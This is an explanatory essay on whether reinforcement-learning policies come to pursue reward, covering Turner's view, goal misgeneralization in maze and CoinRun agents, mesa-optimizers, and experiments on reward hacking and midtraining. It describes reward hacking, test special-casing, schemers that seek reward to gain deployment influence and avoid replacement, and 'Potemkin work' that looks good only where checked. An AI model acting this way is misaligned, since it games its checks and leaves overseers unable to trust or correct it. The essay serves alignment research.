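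Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts, while the targets of selection are particular traits. Sotala thinks the evidence suggests, if anything, that such traits generalize robustly. This weakens Turner's example but fits his account of reward, because reward in a policy gradient is also only a measure of how strongly to update the policy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) proposes a closer comparison. Breeders control the environments their animals grow up in, as developers control training data and reward models, so they have much more influence over which traits emerge than natural selection did.

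Learning within a person's lifetime resembles reinforcement learning more than evolution does, but the evidence from it is mixed. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward and many care weakly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people about to eat pizza would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, which is the same choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. He warns that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, and one choice isn't a reliable pattern, but the example hardly supports his prediction. Human brains also do much besides reinforcement learning, so people's goals are weak evidence about whether a trained policy would pursue reward.

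### What accompanies reward

Turner also has a reply to the selection argument that doesn't depend on biology. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal square, and the square is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the square and for reaching red things. In general, training selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as it does for reward itself. The two graders in the maths experiment would have produced identical policies for the same reason.

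The argument is sound, but it is neutral on whether a policy will come to pursue reward. Pursuing reward is one of the strategies that earn reward, so training doesn't select against it. This strategy may have an advantage when the training tasks are varied, because red objects may accompany reward in one maze and not in the next, while reward accompanies success in every task. Turner acknowledged that a broad curriculum might reinforce thinking about reward across tasks, while each task would reinforce its own skills only narrowly. He added that the same training selects equally for agents that just do the rewarded activities.

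### What Turner changed

By 2025 language models were often exploiting faulty tests, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his view. He answered that "reward hacking" has been used to mean two things since 2016. In specification gaming, a model gets a high score by an unintended route, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of a program's tests. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the reward function to always return the maximum. Turner considers almost everything observed so far to be specification gaming, and cites trials in which a model very rarely tampered with its reward function.

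A model's written reasoning doesn't show whether reward is the model's goal. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, or pursuing reward as a step towards some other goal. It may also have a real interest in reward. Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable test for telling these apart.

Turner has since withdrawn one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training. But language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, because they learned it from the text they were trained to predict. By the rule in the pizza example, reward can then strengthen it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason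 and partly because models may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward. This is a large concession, because his argument about robots that start from nothing relied heavily on their lacking the concept. For language models, he needs to show that training strengthens other thoughts more.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has specified what would prove him wrong. A published result must show a system that, when clearly forced to choose between getting more reward and doing the task, chooses the reward over 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The preference must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A second prediction also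 requires ruling out the stereotype as the cause, for example by finding the same behaviour in a model that wasn't trained on text about AI.

As of December 2026, no published result appears to meet all the conditions. Turner's prediction is harder to refute than the claim it is meant to test, because a counterexample must also involve the model influencing the reward signal. Suppose a user asks for an odd number and the model gives an even one because the grader rewards even numbers. The model is choosing reward over the task. A model that did this reliably would fit Turner's 2022 definition, but it would not count against his prediction unless it also tampered or deceived.

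### Correct answers with bad reasoning

If reward strengthens whatever produced a good output, correct scores could strengthen bad reasoning that happened to produce one. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They gave it programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which they counted as a hack.

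To generate training data, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, filtered out the hacks with a language model, and then checked by hand, finding two or three more. This left 146 outputs with honest programs. They then fine-tuned the model on these outputs but deleted the instruction to pass the tests by any means, a step they call re-contextualization.

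On new problems of the same kind, the re-contextualized model hacked significantly more than the original, while a model trained on honest outputs with the instruction left in place hacked less. Re-contextualized training on honest programs produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In this reasoning, the model mentioned test cases in half of the training outputs, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one output, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and the model considered a workaround for the faulty test before writing the correct program. REINFORCE gives every token the same credit, so a good score for the program also strengthens the reasoning about workarounds.

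The effect depends on the change of prompt. Let $x^{+}$ be a problem with the instruction and $x$ the same problem without it, and let $r(y)$ be 1 for an honest program and 0 for a hack. The first training step is then roughly a policy gradient with mismatched prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{+})}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt to generate outputs and to train on them, so it wouldn't train the model on reasoning that a different prompt had produced. A model that learned to imitate the training outputs perfectly would also never hack, because none of them does. The rise in hacking therefore means that the model learned the outputs' focus on tests more readily than their honest endings, and much longer training might reverse the rise.

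Results on other models fit this reading. Training on the same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often and had more to learn from the honest endings. In every model, re-contextualized training still left more hacking than standard training did. Since the data came from GPT-4o-mini, Azarbal and colleagues infer that the effect doesn't come only from a model picking up hidden quirks from its own outputs.

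Turner counts the experiment as support for his view. Readers of the post objected that filtering out the hacks is itself a shift between training and testing, and that others would have predicted the result. A more serious limit is that the reasoning was part of the output, so the experiment shows that training strengthens written reasoning along with the answer, which the equations already imply. It doesn't test whether reward strengthens the hidden computations behind an output. Training on the programs alone would have helped to separate these two effects, and the researchers agreed that it was worth doing. Their labels were also perfect only for the programs. If the intended goal included sound reasoning, a reward model that judged whole outputs by that goal would have ranked many of the 146 lower. The researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

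### Objections

One objection is that people select for reward even if policies don't pursue it. Researchers keep the algorithms, networks and settings that score highest, and this pressure might eventually produce policies that maximize reward in new situations too. If so, a policy trained with Dreamer, a very general algorithm, should look more like a reward maximizer than the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in order to study their failures. This pressure is real, and Turner allowed that some algorithm might produce reward optimizers. But researchers can select only on the environments they test, where a policy that pursues something that always accompanies reward scores as well as one that pursues reward itself. A better algorithm might instead produce an agent that is more reliable at seeking the rewarded outcome, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, without caring about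 the reward signal.

Other critics object that the title merges two targets, what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the trained policy pursues. A policy gradient algorithm does optimize expected reward, as its derivation shows, even if the policy it produces pursues something else. Similarly, people's use of contraception doesn't refute biologists who say that evolution favours fitness. One of the lines that Turner quotes as a mistake, from a survey of reinforcement learning, begins "The agent's job is to find a policy". That line may be correct, because an agent that finds policies is a learning algorithm. Turner's best reply is that people do confuse the two targets. He recounts a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, seemed to him to claim that trained policies maximize reward by default, though Bengio later appeared to retreat from this. Turner has also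 added a note, in 2023, that limits the essay to policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which leaves out algorithms that plan ahead, such as AlphaZero.

The view's main weakness is that it gives little indication of which goals will form. Turner expects an agent to fix on "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward" before it can fix on reward, and to develop weaker drives towards reward as well. In shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope, an agent's values are a collection of such drives, each active in situations like those that produced it. He has since become less committed to forecasting which drives will form, because he expects the most important systems to be language models working with tools, and doubts that the networks themselves will be agents. The theory doesn't specify which correlate an agent will fix on. In the maths experiment, the correct answer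 and option A were equally correlated with reward, and reinforcement alone gives no reason to expect the model to learn one rather than the other.

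## The view that many goals fit the same rewards

A different view starts from the tie between "answer correctly" and "choose A". In any set of training situations, many goals earn equal scores, so the scores can't determine which of them a policy learns. That depends instead on the network's structure, the learning algorithm, earlier training and chance. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit its data over others. On this view, a policy trained on accurate scores acquires the intended goal only if its learner happens to favour that goal, or if training includes enough distinguishing situations to rule out the others.

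### Choosing an objective and getting a policy to adopt it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt that objective. An accurate reward model solves the outer problem, but the trained system may still adopt a different objective.

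The paper is about trained networks that are themselves optimizers, which it calls mesa-optimizers (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that perform well. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search.

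A mesa-optimizer's own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, can differ from the objective that trained it, $O_{\text{base}}$. Assuming that the network finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects the training score only through the policy $\pi_\theta$ it produces. If two objectives produce the same behaviour in training, they get the same score, however different they are. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn equal reward in those mazes, and only a maze with a blue door and some other red object would distinguish them.

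Two goals can fit the rewards equally well even when the training data show what the reward is for. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that reward arrives when the lamp lights. Anyone studying the timing could work out that the reward is for the light. But a policy whose goal is light and one whose goal is button presses will both press as often as they can, so selecting on behaviour can't favour either. Training can favour one only if it includes a situation in which the two policies act differently.

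Hubinger and colleagues infer that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, since many objectives are indistinguishable from the right one. This inference is shaky because counting objectives gives the odds only if the learner picks among them more or less at random, and their paper lists several reasons why it wouldn't.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves, without a counting argument, that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. In one example, a system learns from correct feedback to answer questions about the temperature, rainfall and wind in weather reports. Someone then asks it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. An honest system would give its best guess, while another might give whatever answer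 the developers would judge to be true. Both could have a perfect record on the training questions. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the second kind of system.

The argument from ties doesn't require the policy to be a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues state it for any learned function. In their version, two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both do well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs, and inductive biases and random effects determine which one training finds. A policy made up entirely of habits can fit this description. Run-time search matters more for the consequences of learning a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer, which does search at run time, to keep pursuing its objective effectively in unfamiliar situations because it works out its actions from that objective.

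### Conditions for goal misgeneralization

Besides low reward, the definition of goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues give requires $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. Both probabilities are averages, one over possible agents and the other over possible devices:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d).$$

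$R$ is a reward function that an agent might be optimizing, $d$ is a policy without a goal, and $\eta$ is how plausible each one is before we observe the trajectory $\tau$. The goals that best explain the trajectory are those with the largest product of $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$.

Langosco and colleagues applied the definition to a small gridworld, where the possible goals were the accessible squares. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy heading for the goal's old square was an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that got stuck after its starting point moved. It was also 0.9999 for a policy that found the goal in its new place, so the first policy is identified as a failure by its low reward. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers judged goals there by watching the agents' behavior.

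Langosco and colleagues propose two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the policy to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But they aren't sufficient, because a policy trained under both may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases.

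### Agents that learned a proxy

The first experimental demonstrations date from 2021 and 2022 and used small agents in video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they later moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

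In a maze version, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer fitted the rewards perfectly.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so location gave no clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had generalized by colour more than by shape. Nothing in its training made either choice more correct, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

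In the "Keys and Chests" experiment, collecting keys was a proxy that never matched the reward exactly. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half of those keys were useless, and collecting them only delayed the reward.

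Shah and colleagues found one of their cases "in the wild", in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent followed an expert partner from sphere to sphere and kept following when an "anti-expert" led it the wrong way. The reward was correct throughout and depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres. The agent was also trained separately to predict where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. It could see its penalties during the test, but training had ended, so they no longer changed its weights. To change course, it would have had to learn during training to treat a penalty as a reason to stop following, and it had no occasion to learn this because its partner in training was always right.

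They also built a game in which an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. As with the lamp, the training data was enough to tell the goals apart, because the agent had earned reward for apples and never for shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had practised in levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

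These environments show that the failure can occur even when the rewards are correct. They provide little evidence of how common it is, because most were built to produce it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge of their own.

### What favours one goal over another

Langosco and colleagues expect policies to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that fit the network's biases better. They also expect policies to learn "denser" proxies, which the agent achieves more often. Keys are denser than opened chests, which may be why the agent learned to collect them.

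Hubinger and colleagues also argue that pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the intended goal. A policy that pursues only the intended goal has to work out, in each situation, which steps lead to it. A policy with a reliable intermediate aim built in by training can skip that work and use the computation to find better plans. This saves more computation in complex environments, which also contain more proxies. They argue that with so many proxies available, at least some will probably have a shorter description than the intended goal.

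These ideas are plausible but hard to use for prediction. Few people could have predicted whether colour or shape would be simpler for the maze agent. Shah and colleagues admit that their account shows only that training could produce either the intended or the unintended goal, not which one it will produce.

Brown and Young set out to make such predictions. Their agents saw 8-by-8 mazes as images and moved through them, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each goal was a combination of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The researchers then made 276 test environments by pairing 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100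 episodes in every test environment.

The object scores that were correct on 89.73% of held-out pairs come from these tests. That figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which also saw unrewarded objects in training, and it excludes near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. "Red" fitted the rewards equally well in both cases, but it outweighed only diamonds, which had less influence than crosses.

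Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue things and diamonds, although the second stage of training never rewarded either. Old goals could block new ones too. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. It already valued red, which was enough to earn the reward, so the rewards did little to make it value crosses.

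### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces each real agent, which has 4.8 million weights, with a simulated agent that has ten adjustable numbers. The simulated agent then goes through the same training stages as the real one.

The method describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, so a red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The ten adjustable numbers, $w$, determine how much the simulated agent values an object:

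$$v=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

The matrix $S$, which is the same for every agent, sets how quickly agents come to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v)$.

To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to make reaching the goal more probable. It adds a bonus for randomness, with strength $\tau$, because real agents don't become perfect. If $\phi^{(g)}$ describes the goal and $v^g$ is its current value, the gradient is

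$$(1-\tau v^g)\,\sigma(v^g)\big(1-\sigma(v^g)\big)\,S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}.$$

This raises the values of the goal's features and stops when $v^g$ reaches $1/\tau$. The next stage starts from the previous stage's final values. In a test with two objects, the simulated agent chooses object $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Finally, an outer loop compares these probabilities with the real agents' choices and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. That makes 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents together.

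A simplified case shows how the method reproduces persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, $w$ starts at zero, and $\tau=1$, so each stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1. The first stage divides that value equally between the goal's two features. If the second goal shares one of them, it starts with a value of 0.5, and training adds only 0.25 to each of its features.

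| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the agent has just finished training on red crosses, but it would still prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross. Reversing the order of training reverses this preference. So we can't predict what an agent will pursue from its last set of rewards alone, even if they are accurate.

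With all 57 numbers fitted, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of comparisons. This figure takes into account how often each agent reached neither object. Excluding those episodes, which leaves only the relative preference between the two objects, lowers the accuracy to 79.03%. A version that used only the last training stage got 71.69% on this second measure. Measured by the error it minimizes, the full method closed nearly four fifths of the gap between random guessing and the best possible result for any method that gives each object a fixed score. The error was barely higher for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

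An alternative version that trained on all of an agent's goals at once, ignoring their order, did almost as well, at 78.58%. The order of training matters when goals share a feature, but most of the variation comes from which goals an agent trained on.

The method's main limitation is that $S$ has to be fitted to the choices of trained agents. The method can extrapolate from some training histories to others with the same kind of network and maze, but it can't predict which features a new kind of network will favour. Brown and Young also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as honesty.

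### Whether these are goals or shortcuts

A sceptic might say that "the agent wants yellow things" overinterprets a network that has only learned to respond to a few pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, give this objection some support. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. Computer images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red or green channel alone.

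Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. On plain black backgrounds, agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes, split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Each agent's preference between the two lines also predicted much of its choice between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

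The keys agent offers similar evidence, because it sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. It seems to have been steering towards anything that looked like a key, rather than pursuing keys themselves.

These findings correct the descriptions of the agents' goals, but the failures still occurred. "Go to whatever shows up in the green channel" is also a proxy goal in the behavioural sense, and it predicts the agent's choices better than "go to yellow things" does. Researchers can refine such descriptions with further tests. In CoinRun, for instance, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

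Rajcic and Søgaard's objection still applies to the gridworld calculation, which could only attribute goals of the form "reach this square".

The channel result is a bigger problem for general claims about which features networks favour. Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly favoured shape. The difference may come from the objects and how the images encode them, since Brown and Young's red, blue and green each used a single channel, which avoided the ambiguity of yellow. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, and seeds can matter a great deal. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line.

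### From mazes to language models

Small maze agents start from random weights and learn only from their mazes, so their failures may be weak evidence about language models. The coin agent is still a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues offered two early examples with language models, but neither is very close to training on accurate rewards. In one, they showed Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then computes an expression. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked, "What's 6?" The other was InstructGPT, which learned from human preferences and gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggested that it had learned to be informative even when this was harmful. But the people comparing its outputs were told to put helpfulness first, so the scores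 may have favoured such answers.

The maths experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a closer match because it used reinforcement learning with correct rewards. Answering correctly and always choosing A would both have earned full marks, and different models learned different behaviours. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up choosing A about 99% of the time, while larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept answering correctly. Larger size doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut across model families, since Llama 3.1-8B also learned to choose A. The training itself may have encouraged the shortcut, because its first stage asked for a letter with no written reasoning.

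The habit carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time after the biased training, compared with 24–32% after training with shuffled options. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, but it clearly shows a policy following position regardless of content.

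Another 200 training steps with shuffled options fixed some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions afterwards. The old proxy persisted after the rewards that produced it had stopped, as happened with the blue diamonds in Brown and Young's mazes.

When several goals fit the same rewards, the documents a language model was trained on can also affect which one it learns. The AI company Anthropic trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by support for America. The company then trained both models on identical examples of the preferences, and each generalized to the value described in its documents.

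In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

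The effect of reading was fragile. When 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who judged the model's goal by asking it would have missed the change.

The model learned from those examples by imitation. When Baines and colleagues instead trained a different model using reinforcement learning with GRPO, the outcome changed again. With imitation, reading about the charter had raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points over a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and every version favoured profit by a small majority. The tasks still didn't distinguish between the motives, so the rewards gave no reason to prefer profit. The models may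 have favoured it because finding the cheapest ship is simpler than applying a charter with seven clauses, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. When the model could reason in writing before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the profitable ship.

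## The view that capable policies come to aim at the grader's approval

Most proxy goals work only in some environments. Going right in CoinRun earns full reward until someone moves the coin, and always choosing A on multiple-choice questions stops working if the options are shuffled. Aiming for a high score works in every training environment, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Some researchers therefore expect a capable policy to work out what its grader rewards and act on it. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists this as one possible outcome for its fictional system Agent-3, separately from goals that merely correlate with reward in training.

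### How motives spread

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. Reward strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. Some of these patterns are motives. A motive to seek X favours the actions the policy believes will lead to X.

The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. A causal graph runs from the agent's actions to the tests and the score, then to the reward, and finally to the influence that the patterns behind those actions will have in deployment. To judge a motive, one places its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence. For example, an agent might want a high number in its reward logs. If it can edit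 the logs without changing the reward used in training, the motive gains no influence. If its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward, training strengthens the motive.

Several kinds of motive lead to the maximum reward on this graph. A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself. A schemer, in the essay's sense, has some other goal, such as more paperclips in the long run, and seeks reward as a means to gaining influence in deployment that would help it reach that goal. A mixture of narrower motives, or "kludge", can lead to just as much reward if it covers all the training tasks.

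Mallen and Shlegeris expect rewards to be flawed, so the intended goal generally doesn't earn the maximum reward. For example, a policy whose goal is correct code loses reward whenever a test is wrong. With an accurate reward model, the intended goal also earns the maximum, which removes much of the usual case for expecting reward-seeking. The remaining case depends on implicit priors, the essay's term for everything besides reward that influences which motives form. The essay compares the combination of reward and priors to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the prior and the evidence.

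The priors favor different motives. Seeking reward is a single goal that applies in every context, so a network might need fewer parameters for it than for many separate motives. But "do what the user wants" also applies widely, and developers can make it salient through the documents and human examples they train the policy on. Narrow motives are faster to act on, since the policy doesn't first have to work out what the grader would think.

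The selection part of this account has an exact form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each output a score $s$ for how strongly it shows some trait, and write $\omega$ for the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a share $q$ of outputs have the trait, the covariance equals $q(1-q)(\bar\omega_1-\bar\omega_0)$, where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average factors for outputs with and without it. A policy that never reasons about its grader has $q=0$, so selection can't make that reasoning more common, as Turner argued. But a trait that doesn't cause any reward can still spread if it occurs more often in outputs that score well.

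Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on correctness, and the suggestions were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. They tracked how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the equation closely accounted for the changes. Calculating $\omega$ requires the policy from after the training step, though, so the equation can explain a change afterward but can't predict it.

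### Wanting approval and wanting what it tracks

Suppose a reward model scores email summaries accurately, and two policies learn to write excellent ones. One has adopted the reward model's standard and aims to write good summaries, while the other aims to get high scores from the reward model. The two policies write the same summaries as long as the reward model scores every summary and neither policy can interfere with it.

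Once nobody is scoring, the first policy's aim still applies, but it is unclear what the second should do. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also treats this as ambiguous. The second policy might act as if it were in training, in case it is. A policy with this habit has an advantage in training, because it keeps trying to score well even when it wrongly believes that nobody is scoring it. The advantage may be small if training never makes the policy as confident that nobody is scoring it as it will be in deployment. A policy without the habit would fall back on its other motives, which could be better or worse.

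The two policies also differ when their judge makes mistakes. An accurate reward model makes none, but after training a policy may work for people who can check only part of what it does. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the likely result "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever someone might check it, and predicts that it will be especially harmful in AI safety research, where quality is hard to verify. An accurate reward model would give such work a low score, so the problem arises when the policy expects a less accurate judge.

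An outsider who gains control of the scoring, or convincingly promises a reward, could also redirect a policy that aims for a high score. A policy that aims for good summaries has no reason to write a bad one in exchange for a high score. Redwood Research suggests that developers, too, might redirect a score-seeking policy by describing a better reward function in the prompt, if the policy has learned to trust their descriptions.

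### Reward as an end and as a means

Reward-seeking is terminal if the policy values the score for its own sake and instrumental if the score is a means to something else. Both can produce the same behaviour in training, but an instrumental reward-seeker has a reason to stop pursuing the score when it finds a better way to achieve its goal.

Counting possible goals favours instrumental reward-seeking, because a great many long-term goals would make reward useful. Terminal reward-seeking needs less reasoning, since the policy doesn't have to work out why reward would help. A policy that pursues reward throughout training may also never use the part of its network that would make it stop, and that part could degrade. Mallen and Shlegeris call this the instrumental becoming the terminal.

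Even the terminal kind covers several targets. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for any policy that ultimately wants influence over the AI's behaviour in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward. One variant seeks reward for the whole episode, the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones discounted:

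$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action that raises that reward also raises the return, so these two variants behave identically. They can behave differently if developers reward individual steps. An influence-seeker, by contrast, will give up reward if earning it would lead developers to retrain or replace the policy.

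Developers could look for some of these motives with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control of its own training in an isolated environment. The table gives the expected response of an idealized policy that believes the offer.

| What the policy ultimately wants | Behaviour under an accurate grader | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | As intended | Declines |
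| Reward on the episode | As intended | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence in deployment | As intended | Declines, to avoid being replaced |
| A long-term outcome that needs influence | As intended | Probably declines, for the same reason |

The test can therefore expose a reward-seeker, but passing it doesn't show that a policy has the intended goal. Real policies will also have mixed motives and may not believe the offer.

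### A toy model of the competition

Whether reasoning about the grader spreads should depend on how well it works compared with learning each task. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models this as a competition between attempts in which the policy reasons about reward and attempts in which it relies on a local skill, one that works in a single environment without reasoning about reward. Each approach has a starting skill level and a "learnability", the speed at which practice improves it. Habits and skills also transfer between environments, more strongly between similar ones.

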